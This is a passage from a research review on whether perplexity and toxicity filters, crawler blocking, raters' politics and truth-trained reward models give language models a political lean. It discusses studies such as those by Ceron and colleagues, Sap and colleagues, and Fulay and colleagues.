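The models predicted nationalist and radical-right texts least well, but they did not generally predict left-wing texts better than right-wing ones. Conservative manifestos were more predictable than those of socialist and liberal parties. In European Parliament speeches, perplexity did not rise or fall steadily from left to right. With the largest Llama base model, it was 17.7 for the main centre-left group, 17.8 for the main centre-right group and 17.9 for the nationalist-leaning Europe of Freedom and Democracy group, compared with 21.0 for the Greens and 21.7 for members outside any group.

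High perplexity does not mean that a text is false. Manifestos consist largely of promises and value judgments, and the manifesto of a small party with its own vocabulary will be harder to predict than that of a large party whose phrases often appear in newspapers.

Lerner and Yvon did not test whether perplexity filters remove more nationalist text than social democratic text, though this is plausible. The filters use a small model trained on Wikipedia, so their perplexity scores may differ from those in the study, and they mostly process ordinary web pages, not manifestos. Running CCNet's model on the same manifestos would be an easy way to find out.

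If the inference is right, such a filter would remove pages for their unusual wording, but it could easily be mistaken for an accuracy filter. Radical-right politicians link to unreliable sites more often than other politicians do, so removing more radical-right text would lower the number of false pages in the corpus. The filter could also remove accurate nationalist pages because of their wording.

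### The political mix of finished corpora

Researchers can also look for a filter's effect in the text that developers ended up with. The 2026 revision of the study by Ceron and colleagues gives these figures for its six datasets.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, later pretraining on more selected text | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
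| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Olmo 3, fine-tuning examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Dolci DPO | Olmo 3, preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

The comparison between Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 comes closest to showing what heavier filtering does. If Dolmino 3 were simply Dolma 3 after another filter, the fall in the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents from 1.77 to 1.66 would mean the filter had kept right-leaning documents about 7% more often than left-leaning ones. But in the previous generation, Olmo 2, the ratio rose from 2.75 in the main set to 3.12 in the more selected one, which would mean left-leaning documents were about 13% more likely to be kept.

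Neither figure isolates a filter's effect, because the Olmo team also made other choices about what went into the later sets. A change of sources, for example, can shift the ratio without any page failing a filter. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to run the filter on a single pool of documents and count each side before and after. The fine-tuning and preference data are even less informative about filtering, because other language models wrote many of the examples.

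The ratios also depend on the classifier that labelled each text's political lean, which missed more left-leaning than right-leaning news articles. The difference was smaller on web documents from Dolma, where the classifier recognised 81% of left-leaning documents and 89% of right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues therefore suggest that the surplus of left-leaning text may be larger than they reported.

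Errors on neutral pages could have the opposite effect. In the news test, the classifier labelled 14% of neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. The rate must be much lower on Dolma 3, where only 6% of all documents got a political label, but it wasn't measured because the test on web documents included no neutral ones. If 1% of the neutral documents in the Dolma 3 sample were wrongly labelled left-leaning, that would be about 4,500 documents, or a quarter of the left-leaning total. Without them, the left-to-right ratio would fall from 1.77 to about 1.33. The classifier's instructions make such errors more likely because they list "estate tax", the official name of an American tax, as a left-leaning term.

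As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from 94 widely read American news outlets. In Dolma 3, 84.6% of these documents came from left-leaning outlets, but 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning. The count supports the finding of a left-leaning surplus, but it also suggests that much of the surplus existed in popular American news before any developer filtered it.

The study's most striking result is a correlation between what the training data supports and what the models support. For eight policy issues, such as environmental protection and restrictions on migration, a language model labelled documents as supporting or opposing the policy. The stance of a dataset is:

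(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, so the difference divided by the total is 0.59. To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting advice websites. They gave each model 72 versions of every statement and sampled 30 answers to each version. The correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data averaged 0.88. It was highest for the fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 (0.96) and lowest for Pythia (0.66), where it was not statistically significant.

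These correlations rest on eight issues each, and the datasets are very similar. The stances of the four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably correlate well even with a dataset it wasn't trained on. Ceron and colleagues say that their results do not show cause and effect. It is reasonable to think that training text influences a model's opinions, since the model learns from it, but the correlations can't show how much a different filter would change those opinions.

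The revised study still does not check which documents are true, so it cannot show whether accuracy explains any of the surplus. The researchers leave the relation between political stance and factuality to future work.

### What crawlers are not allowed to collect

Website owners change the political mix of training text before any filter runs, because some block AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. Of the neutral outlets, 58.0% disallowed GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Outlets with high ratings for factual reporting also disallowed it more often (55.4%) than those with mixed ratings (8.4%) or low ratings (3.7%).

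If a crawler that obeys these rules started with 1,000 left-leaning and 1,000 right-leaning outlets, it could visit 804 of the left-leaning ones and 959 of the right-leaning ones. This would tilt the collection to the right, the opposite of the left-leaning surplus that Ceron and colleagues found. If it started with 1,000 highly reliable and 1,000 unreliable outlets, it could visit 446 of the highly reliable ones and 963 of the unreliable ones, so unreliable outlets would outnumber reliable ones by more than two to one before filtering starts.

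The gap between left and right nearly disappears with another measure of lean. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also classified 15,200 websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared them on Twitter. Of the sites with a strongly Democratic audience, 7.3% blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican audience and 18.5% of the more balanced ones. Moderate sites block more than partisan ones on both measures, but whether the right blocks less than the left depends on which sites one counts and who decides their lean.

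The evidence on reliability is more consistent, but it is less independent than it looks because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. They found that reputable news sites were far more likely than misinformation sites to bar AI crawlers in their robots.txt files. They also found that some sites refuse to serve pages to a crawler whatever their robots.txt file says. For two of Anthropic's crawlers, 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites did this, a much smaller difference than in the robots.txt rules.

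Publishers that block some AI crawlers may still license their text to particular developers. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* have licensing agreements with OpenAI and admit its crawlers while blocking others. Two developers with identical filters could therefore have different political mixes in their training text because they signed different contracts.

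Changes in FineWeb are consistent with reliable publishers withdrawing. Text from outlets with high factual ratings made up 0.46% of its 2020 release and 0.26% of its 2025 release. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found a shift towards partisan sites over the same period, but they do not claim that blocking caused it. They measured educational quality with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and found a slight improvement. The share of text that scored at least 3 rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Highly rated news is too small a part of FineWeb for its loss to change that share much, so a developer who tracked only the quality score would not have noticed that text from the most reliable outlets was disappearing.

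## Do raters' politics change what counts as toxic or unacceptable?

Raters' politics affect how they judge some text, particularly posts about race and about gay and transgender people. The link is weaker for swearing, and in one recent study of chatbot answers, politics did not significantly predict toxicity ratings. Raters also disagree about whether to remove statements they all consider false. Toxicity filters learn from labels that reduce these disagreements to one number. Differences in accuracy probably don't explain any political gap in those labels, because nobody asked the raters what was true.

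### From raters' scores to a filter

*Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) explains that text is usually considered toxic if it would probably make someone leave a discussion. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) sorts most toxicity filters into lists of blocked web addresses, lists of banned words, and classifiers.

Classifiers depend most directly on raters. For Perspective, a popular scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, raters marked comments from online forums that contained obscenity, insults, threats or attacks on an identity group. A model trained on their labels scores new text from 0 to 1, and the developer picks a cut-off, which Jigsaw's guidance allows to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. On C4, a public corpus of English web pages, Longpre and colleagues found that removing text scoring above 0.9 cut 5% of the data, while lowering the cut-off to 0.3 cut 39%.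 Models trained on the heavily filtered versions wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxicity and answering questions.

A developer has to combine several raters' scores into one label before training a classifier, usually by averaging or by majority vote. Suppose five raters score a post about immigration from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very offensive), and the developer labels it toxic if the average is above 3. Each left-leaning rater gives it a 4 and each right-leaning rater gives it a 2.

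| Post and panel | Scores | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration post, three left and two right | 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 3.2 | Toxic |
| Immigration post, two left and three right | 4, 4, 2, 2, 2 | 2.8 | Not toxic |
| Another post, any panel | 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.2 | Toxic |

Replacing one left-leaning rater with a right-leaning one changes the immigration post's label. The other post has the same average as the first row, even though its raters nearly agree. A classifier trained only on averages therefore can't distinguish a political dispute from near agreement.

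Raters on the same political side don't all agree. Suppose 70% of left-leaning raters and 40% of right-leaning raters would call a post toxic. By majority vote, a panel of five left-leaning raters would label it toxic 84% of the time, and a panel of five right-leaning raters would do so 32% of the time. Majority voting would therefore widen the 30-point gap between individuals to 52 points between panels.

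### Conservatism, free speech and offensive posts

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of how American raters' beliefs relate to their ratings. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a dialect common among Black Americans), and five contained swear words. The second study imitated an ordinary labelling project, with 173 people and 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters rated each post. Participants in both studies also answered questions about their attitudes, including whether offensive speech should be unrestricted.

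The table shows how the ratings varied with conservatism and with support for free offensive speech. A negative number means that people who scored higher on that attitude gave lower ratings, and a dash means there was no significant link.

| Study and posts | Conservatism: offensive | Conservatism: racist | Free speech: offensive | Free speech: racist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, anti-Black | −0.37 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.47 |
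| First study, African American English | – | 0.08 (borderline) | – | – |
| First study, swearing | 0.17 | – | – | – |
| Second study, anti-Black | – | – | – | −0.14 (borderline) |
| Second study, African American English | 0.14 | 0.21 | – | 0.22 |

The first study's figures are correlations. Squaring them gives the share of the variation between raters that is associated with politics, which is about 14% to 19% for the anti-Black posts, 3% for swearing and less than 1% for African American English. The second study's figures aren't directly comparable because they come from a regression that accounts for each person rating many posts.

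Conservatives gave lower ratings than liberals to anti-Black posts, but higher ratings to swearing and, at least in the second study, to African American English. Supporters of free speech rated posts in African American English as more racist, so their support does not look like general tolerance. The link between conservatism and lower ratings of anti-Black posts was not significant in the second study, which makes it less certain than the first study suggests. However, the second study had fewer raters and measured each attitude with a single question, so it could have missed a real effect.

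Some of the disputed posts are close to ordinary political argument. One of the five anti-Black posts in the first study contains the question "Where is white history month?" but no slur or swear word. A rater who calls it toxic is judging what it implies about race, and that judgment is likely to depend on the rater's politics. Sap and colleagues did not classify the posts as left- or right-leaning, so their results can't show which side would lose more text if the mix of raters changed.

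Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with their raters' judgments. On the anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The difference was just short of statistical significance, and they call this analysis a pilot, but it is still a reason not to treat a classifier's score as a neutral measurement.

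### Newer studies of raters' politics

For *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) collected 3,750 YouTube comments on American cable news videos about LGBTQ+ topics. They had one Democrat, one Republican and one independent label each comment as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.477 between Democrats and independents, 0.408 between Democrats and Republicans, and 0.396 between Republicans and independents.

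With a majority vote, the Republican on such a panel is probably outvoted more often than the other two, so recruiting equal numbers from each party doesn't give each party equal influence on the label. Pofcher and colleagues also trained a separate model on each group's labels and ran the models on 150,000 new comments. The Democratic and independent models agreed more (0.670) than the Democratic and Republican models (0.572), so the models reproduced the political difference between the raters.

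The results are different for chatbot answers. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to questions related to gender. Politics did not significantly predict how toxic people found the answers, but gender did, with men rating them less toxic than women did. Conservatives also rated the same answers about 28% higher for sensitivity and 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did. Each person rated only five answers, so the study may have missed a small political effect on toxicity.

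Ali and colleagues then trained models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored slightly higher on that quality than models trained on conservatives' ratings, but the two did not differ significantly in toxicity. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, assigned the scores, and its scores for emotional awareness may not match human judgments.

How the developer handled disagreement among raters had a larger effect. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.229 for averages, 0.158 for majority votes, and 0.039 for only the answers on which all raters agreed. In this experiment, averaging worked almost as well as using every rating, although averages still don't show which raters disagreed.

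Politics is only one reason raters disagree. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that raters' ethnicity and gender consistently polarised toxicity labels. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), raters from outside the group being discussed gave higher toxicity ratings than group members to content about Black people, women and LGBTQ+ people, but lower ratings to content about Asians.

Other disagreements may not reflect any settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models using raters' preferences.) A developer who screens raters for consistency can therefore change many labels without considering politics.

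### What audits of toxicity filters measured

C4's developers filtered the original version with a simpler method than Perspective. They removed every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene terms. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier audit, which found that blocklists of this kind filter out non-pornographic writing by gay and transgender people and by sex educators, along with harmless mentions of body parts.

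Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran this blocklist on samples of Common Crawl. It removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A toxicity classifier removed much less, but it also removed a larger share of mentions of women (0.9%) than of men (0.3%).

The 2026 audit tested four toxicity filters, including the C4 blocklist and the Dolma classifier. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people described as cisgender. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Two students can't represent the public, but such a large disagreement suggests the filters remove a lot of text few people would object to.

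None of these audits measured political lean. Longpre and colleagues measured the effects on model performance, and Stranisci and colleagues leave political belief to future work. The indirect evidence doesn't settle which side loses more text. If writing about transgender people leans left, the blocklist probably removes more left-leaning text on that subject. But comments under right-leaning YouTube videos contained more swearing than those under left-leaning ones, and if web pages follow the same pattern, a list of obscene words would remove more right-leaning text. Running the filters on documents that researchers have already labelled for political lean would answer the question.

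Accuracy could explain a gap in such a test only if rude pages were more likely to be false than polite ones. Otherwise the developer would have to defend the gap by showing that one side's pages were ruder by a standard both sides accept.

In their comments, the students gave the loss of a political viewpoint as a reason to keep 54 sentences, and politically slanted framing as a reason to remove 17. One sentence accused the Democratic Party of letting in foreigners to gain voters. None of the four training filters flagged it, but all three guardrails did. (Guardrails are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and answers during use.) The sentence is partisan, but it also makes a factual claim about the party's motives, and a verdict of "unsafe" doesn't show which of these triggered it.

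### Judging a claim and deciding what to do about it

People who agree that a claim is false can still disagree about removing it. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) surveyed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans in 2021 for *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*. Each person saw two political headlines, one that suited their party and one that suited the other, and learned that fact-checkers had established that both were false.

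| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| I would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Some participants disagreed with the fact-checkers and rated about 20% of the headlines as accurate. Appel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the people who agreed that a headline was inaccurate. Republicans were still about half as likely as Democrats to want it removed. The gap also persisted for eight headlines that both parties rated as similarly inaccurate.

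Republicans were as reluctant to remove false headlines that helped Democrats as those that helped their own side, which suggests they weren't just protecting falsehoods that favoured their party. Democrats did show some favouritism, wanting to remove 75% of the false headlines that helped Republicans and 64% of those that helped their own party. About 60% of this difference seems to come from Democrats being more likely to believe the headlines that helped their party.

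These attitudes may change over time. Appel and colleagues cite research from about 15 years earlier in which Democrats were more protective of free speech than Republicans. Labels that depend on such attitudes could therefore go out of date even if the facts stay the same.

People also consider more than truth when deciding what to remove. In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) asked 2,564 Americans whether to remove posts containing misinformation. Participants were 13 percentage points more likely to remove posts denying the Holocaust than posts denying climate change, and 9 points more likely to remove posts with severe consequences than posts with none. Whether the information was completely false or only misleading made relatively little difference. A developer who asks raters what to remove will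 therefore learn more about the harms they fear than about how false they think each post is.

A single "acceptable or not" rating combines a judgment about whether a document is false with a judgment about whether it should be removed. Suppose three groups of raters each read 100 false documents and mark a document unacceptable only if they recognise that it is false and think false documents of that kind should be removed.

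| Group | Recognised as false | Share of these they would remove | Marked unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and strict | 80 | 70% | 56 |
| Accurate and tolerant | 80 | 35% | 28 |
| Less accurate and strict | 40 | 70% | 28 |

The first two groups are equally good at spotting falsehoods, but the ratings make the first look twice as good. The second and third groups produce the same number of unacceptable ratings for different reasons. A filter or reward model trained on the last column can't recover the other two columns, and neither can an auditor who sees only the final labels.

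To keep these judgments apart, a developer could ask raters separately whether a document makes a false claim, whether it is rude, what harm it might cause and whether the developer should remove it. The developer could then check the answers about false claims against records and train a factuality filter on those answers alone. Whether to remove a document is a policy preference, so the developer could survey a representative sample or publish its own rule. Stranisci and colleagues separated some of these questions by asking their students whether to remove each sentence, what harm keeping it could cause, and what harm removing it could cause.

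Asking raters about accuracy separately wouldn't make their answers neutral. In Appel and colleagues' survey, Democrats rated 25% of the false headlines that suited their party as accurate, compared with 11% of those that suited Republicans. Republicans rated 32% of the false headlines that suited their party as accurate, compared with 21% of those that suited Democrats. But factual errors are easier to find and correct when they aren't mixed with views about censorship.

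### Who rates chatbot answers

The people who compare chatbot answers are usually paid crowdworkers or contractors, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). The paper argues that shared working conditions could push many raters' judgments in the same direction, in which case 1,000 ratings would contain less information than 1,000 independent opinions.

Developers often select raters for skill. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic's researchers chose people who wrote well, hoping they would be good judges of answers, and observed an agreement rate of 63% among them. Another team used a "super group" of raters who had agreed closely with experts. Neither criterion is political, but selecting for agreement with experts could have a political effect. If the experts mostly share one political outlook, raters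 with a different outlook will disagree with them more often on topics where politics affects judgment, and so will be less likely to be selected.

Sap and colleagues note that several hate speech datasets used crowdworkers chosen for their liberal ideology. A project might do this to get consistent labels for prejudice, but a general filter built with those labels also reflects that choice of raters.

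Even researchers who want a politically balanced pool of raters can struggle to recruit one. Sap and colleagues screened crowdworkers for political diversity, but 59% of the participants in their first study were liberal and 29% were conservative. Ali and colleagues also aimed for political balance, but conservatives remained underrepresented. In a pool with two liberals for every conservative, a randomly chosen panel of five has a liberal majority 79% of the time. Neither study shows the political makeup of rater pools at large AI companies, which seldom report it.

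Companies disclose little about their filters either. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed language models and found that the reports for ten of them, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention any method of filtering harmful text from the training data. In the report on Google's Gemma, the developers said only that they had used "heuristics and model-based classifiers" to remove harmful or low-quality content.

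Small academic projects sometimes do much better at recording annotators' politics. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic language in several languages, lists the political leaning of individual annotators. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), which covers Portuguese-language comments, measured its annotators' political ideology both by asking them directly and with a standard scale of social and economic conservatism.

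Ceron and colleagues argue that developers should document the political make-up of training data, but do not call for them to balance it. For preference data, the most useful document would be a table of individual ratings that gives each rater's political lean but not their name. An outsider could then recalculate the labels for a different mix of raters and count how many change.

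## Does training a model to prefer true statements move it left?

Training a model to prefer true statements may move it left, but the evidence is thin and conflicting. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. Almost none of the statements concerned politics, yet the models usually scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. The experiment did not establish that the truth of the training statements caused this preference. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used a newer model and a different training method, and found that training on accurate answers about food safety moved the model slightly to the right.

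Developers can try to keep raters' politics out of the labels by training only on undisputed facts or by asking raters about accuracy separately. If even facts about planets and film stars can tilt a model politically, neither step will be enough to prevent a skew.

### Reward models trained only on facts

Developers usually fine-tune a model to be helpful, harmless and truthful at once. If the model then leans further left, as some earlier research found, it is hard to tell which aim caused the shift. Fulay and colleagues isolated truthfulness using four datasets of true and false statements.

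| Dataset | Content | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions designed to draw out false answers | If you say "Bloody Mary" to a mirror, you see your reflection. | If you say it three times, you summon her. |
| FEVER | Facts from Wikipedia | Usain Bolt is a sprinter. | Usain Bolt can't compete in sports. |
| SciQ | Science questions | The ozone layer shields us from ultraviolet light. | It shields us from pollution. |
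| Generated facts | 4,000 simple statements by GPT-4 and Gemini | Orangutans are great apes. | Saturn is the fourth planet from the sun. |

The researchers built the reward models from Pythia, a family of open language models whose pretraining text is public. They used three sizes, all small by today's standards, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). With four datasets, this gave 12 combinations of size and dataset, and they trained a reward model five times for each, using a different random selection of the data each time.

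The standard formula for reward models, which Elle (2025) sets out in *Reward Model Perspectives*, turns the scores of two statements into a probability:

probability that A is better than B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(score of A − score of B)</sup>)

Training adjusts the model so that this probability is high when A is the true statement and B the false one.

The political test used TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs of statements that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote. Each pair has one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs and make the future more sustainable, and the right-leaning one is that government subsidies for clean energy distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. In a pair on paid family leave, the left-leaning statement is that the law should require it, and the right-leaning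 one is that employers should decide whether to offer it.

The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 cases, and the gap usually grew with the size of the model. If each case were an independent coin toss, the left-leaning statements would score higher in 11 or more cases only 0.3% of the time. But the cases are far from independent, because they all use the same political statements and models from the same family. A single quirk of Pythia or TwinViews could therefore affect all 12.

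The experiment also has no baseline. A language model has no reward scores until someone trains it to produce them, so Fulay and colleagues could not measure how far training had moved the scores. They could have trained the same Pythia models on an apolitical goal other than truth, such as preferring shorter sentences, and compared the results, but they leave that to future research. Although the truth-trained models leaned left, we can't tell without this comparison whether truth training was the cause.

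### Which topics leaned left and right

Fulay and colleagues used one regression to estimate how the gap varied by topic for the truth-trained models, and another for three ordinary reward models, which other developers had trained on human preferences. Each figure in the table is the topic's effect plus the regression's baseline gap, which was 0.050 points in favour of the left for the truth-trained models and 0.516 for the ordinary ones.

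| Topic | Truth-trained reward models | Ordinary reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | Left by 0.23 | Left by 0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | Left by 0.12 | Left by 0.54 |
| Renewable energy | Left by 0.11 | Left by 0.86 |
| Immigration | Left by 0.10 | Left by 0.35 |
| Climate change | Left by 0.07 | Left by 1.37 |
| Taxation | Right by 0.03 | Right by 0.13 |
| Death penalty | Right by 0.15 | Left by 0.48 |

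Taken at face value, the scores show weak preferences in the truth-trained models. By the formula above, their baseline gap corresponds to a 51% chance that the left-leaning statement is the better one, and their gap for labour unions corresponds to a 56% chance. The ordinary models' gap for climate change corresponds to an 80% chance.

Reward scores have no common unit, so the table doesn't show that human preferences produce ten times as much slant as facts do. Two models can rank every statement in the same order even if one spreads its scores ten times as widely. Elle found a similar problem when comparing reward models with survey respondents. How closely a model matched people's opinions depended mostly on which model it was, but the models were fairly consistent in which groups they matched more closely.

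The same caution applies to model size. A larger Pythia model may show a larger gap partly because all its scores are more spread out. The count of 11 out of 12 is safer, since it depends only on which side scored higher.

All three ordinary models leaned left, and the larger ones leaned further. Fulay and colleagues divided each model's lean by the spread of its scores, which makes the models easier to compare. But the models also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not explain the pattern.

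### Two checks on the training data

Fulay and colleagues searched the datasets for political keywords and read the matches, because political content among the "facts" would be the simplest explanation for the result. About 2% of TruthfulQA was political, as was less than 1% of each of the other datasets. SciQ, for instance, had 35 items about climate change, including a question about the main cause of recent global warming (human actions). The researchers removed the political items before training the 12 sets of models, so these items can't explain the result. A keyword search can miss political items, but a second search of 1,000 examples from each dataset, using GPT-3.5, also found very few.

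The second check tested whether accidents of wording could explain the skew. If false statements contain the word "not" more often than true ones, and right-leaning statements do too, a reward model could give right-leaning statements lower scores without learning anything about truth. To test this, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each dataset. It counts sequences of one to three words and has had no pretraining, so it has no prior information about politics. If it also favours left-leaning statements, wording is the likely cause.

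The simple classifier's preferences were related to those of the Pythia models on the generated facts, but had no clear relationship to them on the other three datasets. An artefact of wording is therefore a good explanation for the left-leaning preference on only one dataset. Without that dataset, left-leaning statements still scored higher in at least eight of the remaining nine cases.

### Four explanations and how to test them

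The two sample pairs can help distinguish the remaining explanations. The clean energy pair contains claims that evidence could partly settle, while the family leave pair is about what the law should be.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Evidence favours the left-leaning statements | The left scores higher on clean energy, but there is no gap on family leave. |
| Pretraining links factual language with left-leaning positions | The left scores higher on both pairs, and the gaps change when the same facts train a model with different pretraining. |
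| The pairs have a slant of their own | Both gaps shrink when conservatives rewrite the right-leaning statements. |
| The models learned artefacts instead of truth | The clean energy gap reverses when the right-leaning statement is the hopeful one and the left-leaning statement is the complaint. |

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) makes the boldest case for the first explanation. He argues that an honest model will look left-leaning because it should follow the best evidence and expert consensus, and denial of climate change or of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right. He cites the experiment by Fulay and colleagues as support.

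The results by topic don't fit this argument well, though it is reasonable for climate denial. The evidence should help the left most on climate change, yet the truth-trained models' gap there was close to the baseline. Their gap for labour unions was more than three times as large, and disputes about unions are at least as much about values as about facts. It would also be odd to conclude from the same scores that the facts favour the death penalty. The ordinary reward models had their largest gap on climate change, which seems to fit the argument better, but their gap for animal rights, a mostly moral issue, was almost identical (1.36).

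None of the sample pairs that Fulay and colleagues print depends on a plainly false claim, and most consist of statements about what governments should do. Researchers could label each of the 13,855 pairs as checkable or not, then compare the gap between left and right scores in the two groups.

Hagendorff also argues that training for harmlessness favours the left, because it rewards avoiding harm and treating people fairly but not loyalty or respect for authority. That might help to explain why the ordinary reward models lean left, but not why the truth-trained ones do, since they had no training in harmlessness.

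Pythia was pretrained on The Pile, a large text corpus, before it was trained to score statements for truth. If the encyclopedic and scientific writing in that corpus tends to appear alongside left-leaning positions, a model trained to reward factual language may also reward those positions, including on family leave.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Ceron and colleagues found a surplus of left-leaning documents in The Pile and other corpora. Renewable energy was a typical subject of those documents and taxation of right-leaning ones, and the truth-trained models leaned left on renewable energy and right on taxation. But gun laws were also a typical subject of right-leaning documents, and the models favoured the left on gun control by about 0.05. Ceron and colleagues also found that a Pythia model slightly supported restrictive migration policies, whereas the reward models built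 from Pythia favoured left-leaning statements about immigration. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because Pythia gave many unusable answers.

The evidence that reward models can inherit values in general is better. Christian found that the difference between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma narrowed early in training but then stopped shrinking, and that removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. The generated facts in the 2024 experiment made up only about 2,000 pairs, so training on them probably left much of Pythia's pretraining intact. However, the difference between the Llama and Gemma models concerned agency and communion, not left and right.

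Researchers disagree about whether base models, which have not been fine-tuned, lean left. Hagendorff attributes the lean mainly to later training, and Fulay and colleagues cite earlier research in which base models were more right-leaning. But *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models gave mostly left-leaning policy recommendations, though the skew was generally milder than in chatbots. Another language model judged the lean of these recommendations, so its own political bias could have affected the result.

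GPT-3.5 wrote both the left-leaning and the right-leaning statement in each pair, and it may have been better at writing one side. Fulay and colleagues report telling it to match the statements in style and length, but the prompt printed in their paper contains no such instruction. Some of the right-leaning statements sound like an opponent's version of conservatism. One recommends minimising investment in public transport and leaving people to rely on private vehicles, which few conservative politicians would put so bluntly.

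Two of the researchers checked the labels by reading random samples and found no statements on the wrong side. They also asked a small Google model to classify every statement. On average, it gave the left-leaning statements an 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. Some right-leaning statements are worded in ways more typical of the left, such as one defending parents' freedom to choose early education that matches their values. The two sides therefore aren't equally clear, but we can't tell from this result which side the difference helps.

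The simple classifier can detect artefacts that are repeated phrases, but a neural network can learn more general ones. Many of the false statements in FEVER are denials, such as that the musician R. Kelly is incapable of being a musician, or that the film director Blake Edwards refused to direct anything. Many right-leaning statements in TwinViews also oppose something, because the left-leaning statement proposes a programme and the right-leaning one objects to it. A Pythia model might learn from FEVER that negative statements are usually false and apply this to a complaint about clean energy subsidies. The simple classifier would miss this connection because the complaint has no words in common with the denials.

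I find this explanation at least as plausible as the first, given how often reward models rely on superficial features. Fein and colleagues found that a simple correction didn't remove some of these biases, and that the order of the answers could affect even strong reward models. But a bias against complaints doesn't obviously explain why the models trained to prefer true statements favoured the right on the death penalty.

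Fulay and colleagues could narrow the possibilities by training the same models to prefer the false statements. If the left-leaning statements still scored higher, the cause would probably lie in the pairs or in Pythia itself. If the right-leaning statements scored higher, the models must have linked the left with something in the true statements, whether truth or an artefact. The experiment would need little computing time, since the original training took only about 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

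### Newer models and other training methods

Two later studies bear on the effect of model size, though neither trained models on facts. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, used the voting advice tool Wahl-O-Mat to compare language models' answers with the positions of German parties. Larger models were closer to left-leaning parties, and the language of the questions also affected the results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) likewise found that larger models tended towards the libertarian left, but warns that a small model may score near the centre only because it doesn't respond reliably to the content of the questions. The same could be true of Pythia. Its larger models may have understood the political statements better, in which case the growing gap is little evidence about the effect of training on truth.

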